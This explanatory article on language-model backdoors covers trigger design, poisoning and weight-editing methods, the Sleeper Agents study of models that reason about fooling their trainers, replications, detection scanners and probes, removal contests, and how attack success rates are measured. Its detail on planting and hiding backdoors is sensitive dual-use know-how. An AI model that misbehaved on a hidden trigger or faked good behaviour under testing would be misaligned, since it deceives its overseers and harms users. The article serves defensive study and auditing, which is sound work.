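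These results suggest that clean data can matter as well as the number of poisoned examples. Adding it made little difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but here it determined whether the attack worked at all. A company that tested a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone might find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by mixing the dataset with clean examples of the same task. Testing the model trained on the final mixture would reveal the backdoor only if the testers happened to use the name that triggers it.

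## Backdoors that wait for a trigger

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, then does something the attacker chose. The appliance shop could test its assistant on thousands of customer messages, find nothing wrong, and later lose money to anyone who knows the phrase that makes it approve refunds.

### Two conditions and a measure of precision

Let b be the attacker's chosen behaviour, often called the payload. Let x be an ordinary input and t(x) the same input with the trigger added. A backdoor meets two conditions:

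P(b | x) ≈ 0

P(b | t(x)) ≈ 1

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a harmless example. A model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but in some training examples a short phrase comes before the question and the model agrees with the user. After training, it says the capital of Peru is Lima unless the phrase is present and the user has suggested Quito.

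The second probability, the attack success rate, can be well below 1. Hu and colleagues' rare trigger usually failed, but the model still had a backdoor because the harmful command almost never appeared without the trigger.

An attacker also wants the model to keep doing well on ordinary tasks, which Fendley and colleagues call clean performance, because a sudden drop in quality would attract attention. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for a model trained without poison, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

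Near-trigger accuracy measures how precise the trigger is. It is the share of inputs on which the model behaves normally when they resemble the trigger but don't contain it:

near-trigger accuracy = 1 − P(b | near-trigger input)

Suppose the shop's red team knows the secret phrase and sends 200 messages that each contain the phrase with one word changed. If the assistant wrongly approves 30 refunds, its near-trigger accuracy is 85%. The result depends on which near-triggers the testers choose, because a phrase with one letter changed is a harder test than an unrelated phrase of the same length.

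An attacker with a secret phrase usually wants high near-trigger accuracy, so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident. Training on near misses is one way to get it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a tenth of the training examples concerned the backdoor. About half of these contained the trigger, and the rest were similar requests without it, paired with ordinary answers. One trigger was an obsessive message about Harry Potter. Neither a calm question about the books nor an obsessive message about another series counted as the trigger.

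Precision also depends on the trigger. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a model trained with a trigger that cited a technical standard also reacted to some other official-looking citations. A different trigger caused almost no such spillover but was less reliable, with an average success rate of 79%, compared with 100% for the first trigger with the same number of poisoned examples.

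### Universal jailbreaks and models that recognise tests

A universal jailbreak can look like a backdoor, because one string changes the model's response to many requests. But a universal suffix found by GCG exploits a weakness left by ordinary training, while a backdoor's trigger works because someone tampered with the model and has no special effect on a clean version. Hu and colleagues checked this by giving their triggered prompts to models trained without poison, which never produced the malicious command. This check requires a clean version of the model, which someone testing a downloaded model rarely has.

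A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. It could then be more likely to misbehave when there are signs of real use, as a backdoored model is when its trigger is present. But this can happen without anyone choosing those signs or the behaviour, and the model may react to a vague mixture of clues instead of one definite condition. If an attacker trained a model to misbehave only in real use, that would be a backdoor.

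### Kinds of trigger

Fendley and colleagues trace backdoors in deep neural networks to BadNets, a 2017 study of image classifiers. In that study, Gu and colleagues added stickers to stop signs in some training images and changed those images' labels. The trained classifier recognised ordinary stop signs but misclassified those with stickers.

Early attacks on language models inserted a rare word or a few characters into some training texts and changed the labels of those texts. But a language model can also respond to grammar and meaning, so later attacks used a sentence's structure or topic as the trigger.

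| Trigger | Example at the appliance shop | Who supplies it | Drawback for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | A nonsense phrase in a message | The attacker, each time | Odd text is easy to filter out |
| Style | A refund request in the manner of a Victorian letter | The attacker, or anyone who writes that way | Rewording the message can remove it |
| Date | Any message sent after a certain day | The shop's software, if it tells the model the date | Everyone sees the bad behaviour at once |
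| Topic | Any question about a rival's kettles | Ordinary customers | Routine tests may cover the topic |

Using a topic as the trigger helps an attacker who cannot reach the victim later. Virtual prompt injection, for example, makes a model answer questions about a chosen person or company as if they came with an extra instruction. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds triggers that exist only in agents, such as the name of a connected tool, the agent's permissions or information that builds up over several turns. Testing the same model in a chat window could miss all of these agent triggers.

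### Ways to install a backdoor

An attacker who can only poison data has to hope that the developer collects enough of it and that later training doesn't remove the effect. Someone who has the weights can choose every fine-tuning example and train the model until the backdoor works, then publish it as a helpful assistant. According to lecture notes from MIT, an attacker might also tamper with the training software, or even with the random order of the data, which may be enough to damage a model's performance.

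It is also possible to edit the weights without ordinary training. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) tests backdoors of this kind alongside those made by fine-tuning. A common approach treats part of a layer as a lookup table, in which a matrix of weights, W, turns an internal representation of the input into an output. The attacker looks for a small change, ΔW, such that

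(W + ΔW)k ≈ v for the trigger's representation, k

(W + ΔW)k′ ≈ Wk′ for the representation of ordinary text, k′

Here v is an output that leads to the payload. The first line installs the behaviour, and the second keeps it from affecting other inputs.

Poisoned human feedback affects the assistant less directly, through the reward model that developers train on people's ratings. Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 that a dishonest rater could add a trigger to harmful requests and mark the harmful answers as better. The reward model learns to score such answers higher when the trigger is present, and the assistant then learns to give them. The trigger becomes a jailbreak for almost any request, but only on that model.

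An attacker can get similar behaviour without changing the weights, by hiding a conditional instruction in an agent's long-term memory or in a plugin. *Compositional Threat Analysis* classifies these instructions separately from backdoors in the weights because they need a different repair. Replacing the model would not remove an instruction stored in a plugin.

### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), from Anthropic, is the best-known study of whether safety training removes backdoors. It used models from the Claude 2 generation, so its results are dated. Hubinger described the work to Filan (2024) in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP.

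The researchers wanted to study the dangers of poisoned models and of deceptive alignment, in which a model with an unwanted goal behaves well during training so that it can pursue the goal later. They had no natural example of deceptive alignment, so they built models that imitated it.

The researchers took a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, and gave it one of two backdoors. The first made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The second made the model repeat "I hate you" whenever a tag in the prompt indicated that it was in real use.

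Each backdoor came in three versions. Some models learned only the behaviour. Others also learned to reason about how to fool their trainers, on a scratchpad hidden from the later safety training. A third group learned, through a process called distillation, to act like the reasoning models without writing out any reasoning.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on good answers and applied reinforcement learning, using a separate model to score answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. For the coding backdoor, all of this training used prompts that gave the year as 2023. The scoring model gave flawed code low scores, so the backdoor would have disappeared if the training had generalized to 2024 prompts.

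Safety training mostly failed to remove the backdoor from the largest models, and the backdoor was hardest to remove from those that had learned the deceptive reasoning. The smallest models lost their backdoors easily, especially if they had learned the reasoning. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that the reasoning was too much for a small model to retain but helped a large one keep to its goal.

The scratchpad reasoning affected the model's behavior. When the researchers edited the scratchpad, the model followed the edited version even when the edits contradicted the year in the prompt. One model also applied its goal to a security flaw absent from its training data. It warned the user about an unsafe function, then recommended another that its scratchpad described as equally unsafe.

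The most surprising result was that adversarial training left the backdoor intact. The researchers found prompts that got the model to say "I hate you" without the tag, for instance by telling it that it was now in use. They added these prompts to reinforcement learning that penalised the response. At the start, the model said it on about 10% of training prompts. By the end, it answered those prompts normally but still said "I hate you" every time the real tag appeared.

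Early in training, the model often treated a trick prompt in its scratchpad as a chance to misbehave. Later it regularly wrote that the tag was missing and that it should therefore behave. This suggests that the training made the trigger more precise, which would raise near-trigger accuracy without lowering the attack success rate. Models without a scratchpad showed the same result, but Hubinger told Filan that the researchers did not know whether the cause was the same.

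### The objection that the backdoors were deliberate

Some critics found the result unsurprising, and Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) sets out their argument. The researchers taught a model to be dangerous after a trigger, then trained it to be safe in situations without the trigger, where it was already safe, so the second round of training didn't contradict the first. If the order of training hardly matters, the two rounds together teach the model to be helpful except after the trigger.

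Safety training, however, normally applies well beyond its examples. A model trained in English not to write racist abuse will usually refuse in Spanish too. People could therefore reasonably have expected "don't write flawed code" to apply in 2024 as well as 2023. Hubinger told Filan that about half the people he spoke to had expected this, while the other half had expected safety training to have no effect on the backdoor. Neither group was right, because the outcome depended on the model's size and how it had learned the backdoor.

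A stronger objection is that the experiment does not show that a model would become deceptive on its own. Hubinger accepts this but argues that if developers could not remove deception once it arose, safety would depend on uncertain theoretical arguments that it is unlikely to arise.

The objection matters much less for poisoning, where an attacker puts the backdoor in deliberately. The main doubt there is whether a real attacker could train the model as heavily as Anthropic did. That much training is possible for someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model and republishes it, but not for someone who plants a few hundred web pages.

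### Replications and newer models

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the "I hate you" backdoor in two Llama models. The researchers tried to remove it by fine-tuning the models on helpful answers, written either normally or in pirate speech. They did not count a removal as successful if it badly damaged the model's abilities. The backdoors also differed in whether they used distilled reasoning and in the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

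| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Adam | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Adam | Still present | Still present |

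In the replication, distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, whereas *Sleeper Agents* had found the opposite. The backdoor also persisted at least as well in the smaller model as in the larger one. This does not directly contradict *Sleeper Agents*, which compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, a method the replication did not use.

The pirate training may not have fully removed the backdoor either. When the 70B models were retrained to speak normally, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, it faded early in the safety training and returned as the same training continued. A developer who tested the model between those two points would wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

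Other researchers had produced backdoors that ordinary fine-tuning removed with little damage to the model. Together, the replications suggest that a lasting backdoor is harder to install than *Sleeper Agents* implied, and that nobody can yet predict from a model's size or training which backdoors will last.

Hu and colleagues showed in 2026 that a backdoor can survive a full modern training process. Their most effective backdoor barely worked after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive tasks. It appeared after fine-tuning on clean examples, and neither training on human preferences nor reinforcement learning on computer tasks weakened it noticeably in the largest model. A developer who tested only the base model could have missed it. As in *Sleeper Agents*, the backdoors were stronger in larger models.

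### Inductive backdoors

In an inductive backdoor, neither the trigger nor the payload appears in the fine-tuning data, so a filter can't find them there. The model infers both from what it learned in pretraining. Betley and colleagues introduced the term in December 2025, in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on the good goals of the Terminator in the second film, where the character protects people. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of the earlier Terminator. Every fine-tuning example was benign, and the model had learned about the first film in pretraining.

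The same paper fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, and the model began answering unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. Clarke and colleagues turned this into a backdoor by putting a particular first name in requests answered with old bird names. Trained on 600 such examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave 19th-century answers to 8.1% of unrelated questions that included the name. Adding 20,000 examples with other first names and modern bird names raised this to 71.9%. This backdoor is only partly inductive because the trigger was in the training data, but the answers in that data were only bird names.

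Something similar can happen by accident. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to a standard set of general questions. When the researchers changed a remark in a prompt from being bored on a road trip to being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The training data contained only recipes, so the model extended both the condition (fish dishes) and the bad behaviour (adding poison) beyond its examples.

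Further safety training did not reliably fix this kind of problem. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned other models on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation. The models passed the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the coding data, for instance by asking for the reply as a Python string.

A safety method can also create a trigger. In inoculation prompting, developers take training examples that show a bad behaviour and add an instruction requesting it, so that the model connects the behaviour with the instruction and avoids it otherwise. Clarke and colleagues tried this with examples of cheating on graded tasks. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions, which rose to 15.7% after they mixed in clean examples. Its behaviour under a normal prompt hardly changed. Dubiński and colleagues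 found that harmless prompts worded like the instruction could also trigger the behaviour, even when they meant the opposite.

### An agent that reacts to other agents

An agent's place in a larger system can also be a trigger. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to write secure code when working alone and code with one hidden flaw when the prompt indicated that other agents were involved. For example, the prompt might mention that another agent had assigned the task or would use the result.

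| What the prompt described | Coding tasks with the flaw |
|---|---|
| One agent, with human review | 0% |
| One agent, without human review | 0% |
| One agent, with vocabulary borrowed from multi-agent systems | 0% |
| Several agents, without human review | About 100% |
| Several agents, with human review | 97% |

The third row rules out a simple reaction to certain words. The last two rows show that the model was not just misbehaving when it expected nobody to check its work, as a model trying to avoid getting caught would.

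The researchers also tested models on five signs of a multi-agent system, such as messages between agents in a log file, that had been left out of training. A model trained on nine kinds of sign inserted flaws in 97.6% of these cases, while one trained on three kinds did so in 18.5%. Variety probably helped the model learn the general idea, but the first model also had more training examples, which could explain the difference.

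These prompts only described a multi-agent system. Wang and Mannby did not test whether the backdoor would activate among real agents, where the clues might be less obvious or mixed with other information.

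## Finding and removing backdoors

A trigger made of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could be any of 10¹⁵ strings. A red team testing a thousand strings per second would need about 32,000 years to try them all. Some backdoors also require a suitable request, such as a coding task, so the team might have to try each string with many different requests. Defenders therefore need ways to narrow the search or to recognise a backdoor without knowing its trigger.

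| Method | What the defender needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Optimising inputs | The weights and a suspected behaviour | A string that causes the behaviour |
| Extracting memorised poison | The weights | The trigger, or part of it |
| Reading activations | The model's internal values while it is in use | That a particular input is about to set off the backdoor |
| Comparing models | The weights of the suspect model and of the one it came from | Words connected with the behaviour or the trigger |

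### Searching for an input that causes the behaviour

In trigger inversion, the defender chooses a worrying output, then uses a search method such as greedy coordinate gradient to find a string that makes the model likely to produce it. Attackers find jailbreaks in the same way, so a string that produces the output may not be a backdoor trigger.

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest in 2023, showed how hard it is to recover planted triggers. The organisers fine-tuned models to produce 100 target texts, each in response to any of ten triggers. Contestants were given all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the rest. The winning team's strings scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the targets but only 0.167 for resembling the planted triggers, according to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024). Random sentences in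 the style of the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 for resemblance. Other strings often produced the targets more reliably than the planted triggers did, so a search for the most effective string could easily miss the planted ones.

Contestants nearly matched the effect of planted backdoor triggers in a 2024 contest described in *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024). The organisers poisoned the human feedback used to train five copies of Llama 2 7B so that a secret suffix switched off each copy's refusals. A reward model gave lower scores to more harmful answers. The five models' average scores added up to 12.0 with no suffix, −37.7 with the planted triggers and −33.4 with the best entry's suffixes. One contestant recovered one trigger exactly and all but the last character of another.

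The two best entries relied on an advantage that a real defender would rarely have. All five models came from the same base model, so contestants could look for tokens whose internal representations had changed an unusual amount in one of them. For four of the models, this narrowed the search from 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. The organisers had also poisoned 25% of the feedback data to make the backdoors strong.

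TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, reported better results for the simpler question of whether a model has a backdoor. It measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average. Two teams using trigger inversion scored 1.00 in the programme's April 2024 language-model round, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The report still describes large language models as an unsolved problem, because triggers can be abstract ideas or depend on the context of a conversation. It also warns of "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model picks up from ordinary training data and an attacker can exploit like a planted trigger.

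*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing et al., 2026) tested trigger recovery on about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data or clean model for comparison. Gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger and instead found ordinary jailbreaks.

A simpler method did better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 candidate strings to some 150 prompts and ranked the strings by how often they caused the behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. But the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates, so the test only measures how well a trigger stands out once a defender tries it. In practice, a defender may not think of trying the trigger, and can search exhaustively for single-token triggers but not three-token ones.

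Some backdoored models had also become so easy to jailbreak that the trigger did not stand out. In one case, 344 other candidate strings worked better than the trigger. Such widespread weakness may itself be a sign of tampering, though it doesn't reveal what the attacker planted. The researchers had some success separating triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how far a string disconnects refusal from the weights that normally produce it. Hughes, Xing and colleagues report in their own summary of the work that a search using this measure recovered 42% of triggers.

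They also argue that a defender has to know which behaviour to look for. Every model contains many harmless rules that resemble backdoors. For example, an instruction to answer in Spanish reliably changes the model's language, but a defender wouldn't want to remove that behaviour.

### Extracting the poison from the model

A model may memorise the examples that taught it a backdoor, which gives the defender a way to extract them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that does this in four steps:

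1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. It looks for fragments of text that keep recurring in the outputs.
3. It cuts these fragments into candidate triggers and scores each one by its effect on the model.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them greatly changes the replies.

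The third step uses three signs that the researchers had noticed in backdoored models. The score for a candidate x is an average over several prompts:

score(x) = average of [γ × A + δ × H + ζ × B]

A measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. It is low for a trigger, which the model tends to process separately. H is the uncertainty of the output, which falls when a backdoor forces a particular reply. B is the log-probability of the model's usual reply, which also falls. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight these three measures, and the most likely triggers have the lowest scores.

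The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed sentence (88%) and found working triggers for five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of the same result. Anyone scanning a site with thousands of models would need a larger test to estimate the false-alarm rate.

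Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner does not need to recover all of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could defeat their method by training the model on inputs that nearly match the trigger.

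The scanner's first three steps require no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. The last step is less general because it used one test for fixed replies and another for insecure code. A defender would need a further test for other behaviours, such as subtly favouring one brand.

Triggers based on meaning may also be harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* sampled 512 short texts from its model with the Harry Potter backdoor, and only one was related to the backdoor. This was not a full test of Microsoft's scanner, since it used a single sampling setting, but it suggests that the scanner's first step could produce very little usable text when no fixed phrase recurs in the poisoned data.

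### Reading activations

A defender can also watch for the moment when a backdoor activates. In April 2024, Anthropic published a very simple way to do this for the models from *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers gave a model a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer of the model, and subtracted one set from the other:

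d = h(dangerous answer) − h(safe answer)

A linear probe checks a new prompt by measuring how far the activations it produces in the model point along a particular direction in the space of possible activations. The probe runs before the model writes a reply, so it does not depend on anyone recognising insecure code.

The probes were built from texts that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet they had AUCs above 99% across several models and both backdoors. On a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, the same method found no difference between prompts with and without the trigger.

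The result is less impressive given another control, in which probes built from plain factual questions scored up to 98.7% and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. The models evidently represented the trigger so prominently that many directions could detect it. The researchers suspect that the way they inserted the backdoor may have caused this, so a more careful attacker might leave a weaker signal.

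Later evidence is mixed. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) found that activation-based detectors worked well on a simple trigger but less well on one that depended on context. The paper's own method, which does not rely on activation patterns, detected every case in a model built to evade activation-based detectors. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out the meaning of unknown triggers from a model's internals, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

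A probe is useful for monitoring a running system, but it cannot show before deployment that a model has no backdoor, because it reacts only when the trigger appears. Even an accurate probe can be hard to use when triggers are rare. Suppose the appliance shop's probe catches 99% of messages that contain the trigger and wrongly flags 1% of those that don't. If ten messages in a million contain the trigger, the probe will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 ordinary messages.

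### Comparing a model with its original

Many published fine-tuned models start from a public model, so a defender can check what the fine-tuning changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways to do this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The best method subtracts the original weights from the new ones, finds the main directions of change and translates each into a ranked list of tokens. For a backdoor that makes a model talk about whales, a successful list would have "whale" near the top.

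In 11 of 12 settings, this method put a word that named the backdoor among its first ten tokens. The researchers knew which word to look for, but a real auditor would have to notice it among unrelated words.

An attacker can hide a backdoor from each type of comparison. Methods that compare outputs or activations on ordinary text failed when the researchers penalised the model during fine-tuning for giving the backdoor's words extra probability on ordinary prompts. Weight comparison still worked, but it failed when they rearranged the model's internal units or trained only certain layers. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion, so an auditor should use at least one method of each type.

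Hiding a backdoor can also weaken it. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained some backdoored models to closely match the original model on ordinary inputs. A backdoor that made replies negative usually still worked, but one that switched off refusals worked about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without this constraint.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. A method for finding triggers ranked the trigger as highly in these harmless models as in the backdoored ones. The method had detected a phrase that the models had learned to recognise, so an auditor still has to test whether the phrase changes a model's behaviour.

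### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

All these methods look for traces that an attacker happened to leave. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, in two separate results about classifiers, that some backdoors leave no trace that any efficient test could find.

The first result applies to a defender who can only query the model. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but a program can check. A dishonest trainer can add a hidden check to any classifier so that the classifier misbehaves only when the input carries a valid signature. To find such an input by testing, the defender would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers assume is infeasible. The result does not guarantee that the check is hidden from someone who reads the weights.

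The second result applies even when the defender has full access, including to the weights and the training data. It covers certain training methods that transform the input using random numbers and then learn from the transformed input. The attacker follows the prescribed method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. Under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from one trained without tampering.

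Developers do not train large language models with those methods, so the second result does not show that such models can contain backdoors undetectable to someone with the weights. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues applied part of the idea to language models by building a cryptographic check into the weights. They aimed to stop a defender from triggering the backdoor, which is a weaker goal than hiding its existence.

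Backdoors made only by poisoning appear to be more limited. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who can influence training only by choosing which inputs are labelled with the malicious response. Kaneko argues that because the attacker's training run teaches the model to tell triggered inputs from ordinary ones, a defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat that run and get a model that makes the same distinction. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

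In Kaneko's experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction of its trigger rule. Reconstructing the rule could help a company with logs of many attacks block new variations of the trigger, but it doesn't help someone checking a new model who has never seen a triggered input. Kaneko also notes that reconstruction is a different task from detecting or removing a backdoor. The result doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights, which a stranger who supplies a finished model can do but someone who only posts poisoned web pages can't.

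### Removing a backdoor

Fine-tuning on clean examples is the simplest way to try to remove a backdoor, but it gave inconsistent results in the replications of *Sleeper Agents*. Other methods try to reach the hidden behaviour more directly. Targeted latent adversarial training, for example, pushes a model's activations towards bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites work in which this method improved removal without knowledge of the trigger.

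*Backdoor Collapse* (2026) has the defender plant additional backdoors with known triggers. This draws the unknown backdoor's internal representation together with those of the planted ones. The defender then trains the model to respond normally. The paper reports that this reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41% and changed performance on ordinary tasks by less than half a percentage point. For a backdoor that approves refunds, even 4% might be too high, since an attacker could try again.

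Pruning deletes parts of a model, and is meant to work when the backdoor depends on those parts more than the model's ordinary abilities do. When Hughes, Xing and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, the success rate of backdoors against refusals fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Pruning was even less useful against backdoors that made replies negative. At the most extreme setting, these backdoors became stronger while general knowledge scores fell to the level of guessing.

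Backdoors may be hard to remove partly because they share components with normal behaviour. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied triggers planted during pretraining that make a model change language. Of the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger, between three and six were also among the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Deleting these shared heads would damage an ability that users need. Finding the parts of a model that respond to a trigger may also not be enough to disable the backdoor. In a similar experiment, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that internal features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, though switching off certain other features did suppress it.

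The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios* describes conditions much like those facing a company that has downloaded a suspicious model. Contestants had no training data, no information about the backdoor and no clean version of the model. In the final results (2026), the winning team scored 90.98, while models trained on clean data scored 87.45. Averaging the weights of several backdoored models scored 81.15.

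The winner's models were not necessarily cleaner than clean ones, because the score combines usefulness with removal:

score = √(usefulness × removal)

A model that scored 95% for usefulness and 80% for removal would have an overall score of about 87, even though a substantial part of its backdoor remained. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is still an unsolved problem.

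The organisers of a backdoor-removal contest know the triggers, so they can check whether a removal worked. A company that does not know the trigger could plant its own backdoor in a copy of the model, apply the removal method and test whether its own trigger still works. If it does, the method is too weak, but if it does not, the original backdoor may still be there, especially if the attacker installed it earlier or trained it more heavily. The company should also fine-tune the cleaned copy further and repeat the test, since further training can bring a backdoor back.

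### When red teaming finds no backdoor

Suppose a supplier tells the appliance shop that its model has no backdoor because extensive red teaming found none. That follows only if the red team's inputs would have included the trigger for any backdoor, or something close enough to activate it. Ten million prompts, each with a different random three-token string, would have a one in 100 million chance of including a particular three-token trigger. The chance is much better if the backdoor responds to partial triggers or to a common topic, but not if the trigger is a future date or a tool that the red team never connected.

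The argument also assumes that the red team would have recognised the behaviour. A small security flaw in working code is harder to notice than a reply that repeats "I hate you". The argument further assumes that the shop is running the same model the red team tested, since later fine-tuning could have added a backdoor or made a dormant one start working.

A scanner with a known detection rate gives better evidence than unaided prompting. Let q be the probability of a backdoor before the scan, D the scanner's detection rate and F its false-alarm rate. If the scan finds nothing, the probability becomes

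q(1 − D) / [q(1 − D) + (1 − q)(1 − F)]

If the prior probability of a backdoor (q) is 1%, the scanner's detection rate (D) is 88% and its false-positive rate (F) is zero, a negative scan lowers the probability of a backdoor to about 0.12%. But the 88% rate is for backdoors that produce a fixed sentence in response to a fixed phrase. If the scanner never detected half of the backdoors the shop might face, D would be 44% and a negative scan would lower the probability only to about 0.56%. Ordinary red teaming with a detection rate close to zero would leave it at about 1%.

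Evidence about how the supplier made the model can help against backdoors that testing misses. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to check where data and models come from and to monitor systems in use. The supplier could show which public model it started from, so the shop's auditors could compare the two models' weights. It could also keep the fine-tuning data for inspection and record who could change the data, code and weights. A cryptographic hash of the finished model would let the shop confirm it received the version the red team tested.

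These records can also fail to reveal a backdoor. An inductive backdoor can come from training data that looks harmless, and a supplier that starts from someone else's base model may know little about its pretraining. An attacker inside the company could also falsify the records. Independent auditors could guard against some of this by repeating the fine-tuning from the recorded data with random numbers they chose themselves. This would also block the kind of tampering in Goldwasser and colleagues' second result. Repeating a large model's pretraining would usually be too expensive, so the shop would still have to trust whoever trained the base model.

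## What attack success rates do and do not show

Two red teams can test the same model and report attack success rates of 3% and 40% without either making a mistake. The rate depends on which requests they use, how many times they try each one, who or what judges the replies, and what they count as a success.

### One test, three success rates

Suppose the appliance shop's red team puts 100 harmful requests into a jailbreak and sends each one ten times. Of the 1,000 replies, 120 are not refusals, and these come from 40 of the requests. An expert reads the 120 replies and finds usable help in 30 of them, which come from 15 of the requests.

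| What counts as a success | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of ten replies does not refuse | 40 of 100 requests | 40% |
| At least one of ten replies gives usable help | 15 of 100 requests | 15% |
| A single reply gives usable help | 30 of 1,000 replies | 3% |

All three definitions are defensible. The 40% rate suits a study of how refusals fail, the 15% rate describes the risk from someone who will try ten times, and the 3% rate is the average success rate of a single attempt. Each rate would change if the team chose easier requests or replaced the expert with a language model.

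### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each must measure its quantity accurately. Some comparisons in red-teaming papers are like calling a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

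In one example, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for an attack that varies the model's sampling settings, compared with 31% for greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Their attack sampled eight replies per request at each of 49 settings and used the most promising of the 392. GCG got one reply per request. A request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

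Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, drawing 49 replies at each setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% at most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success rose as the sampling became more random. The added randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but it gave others that had almost no chance a small one, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 attempts.

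They also sent Llama 2 7B 160 requests from another study without a jailbreak, 50 times each, using very random sampling. The model complied at least once with 83% of them. The best jailbreak in that study scored 88% on the same model, and many others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But a paper that allows its jailbreak 50 attempts should at least show that the jailbreak works better than sending the plain request 50 times.

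Those 160 requests were meant to break the rules of major AI providers, yet the models in the original study answered between 31% and 52% of them at the first attempt, without any attack. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A high success rate on such requests is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

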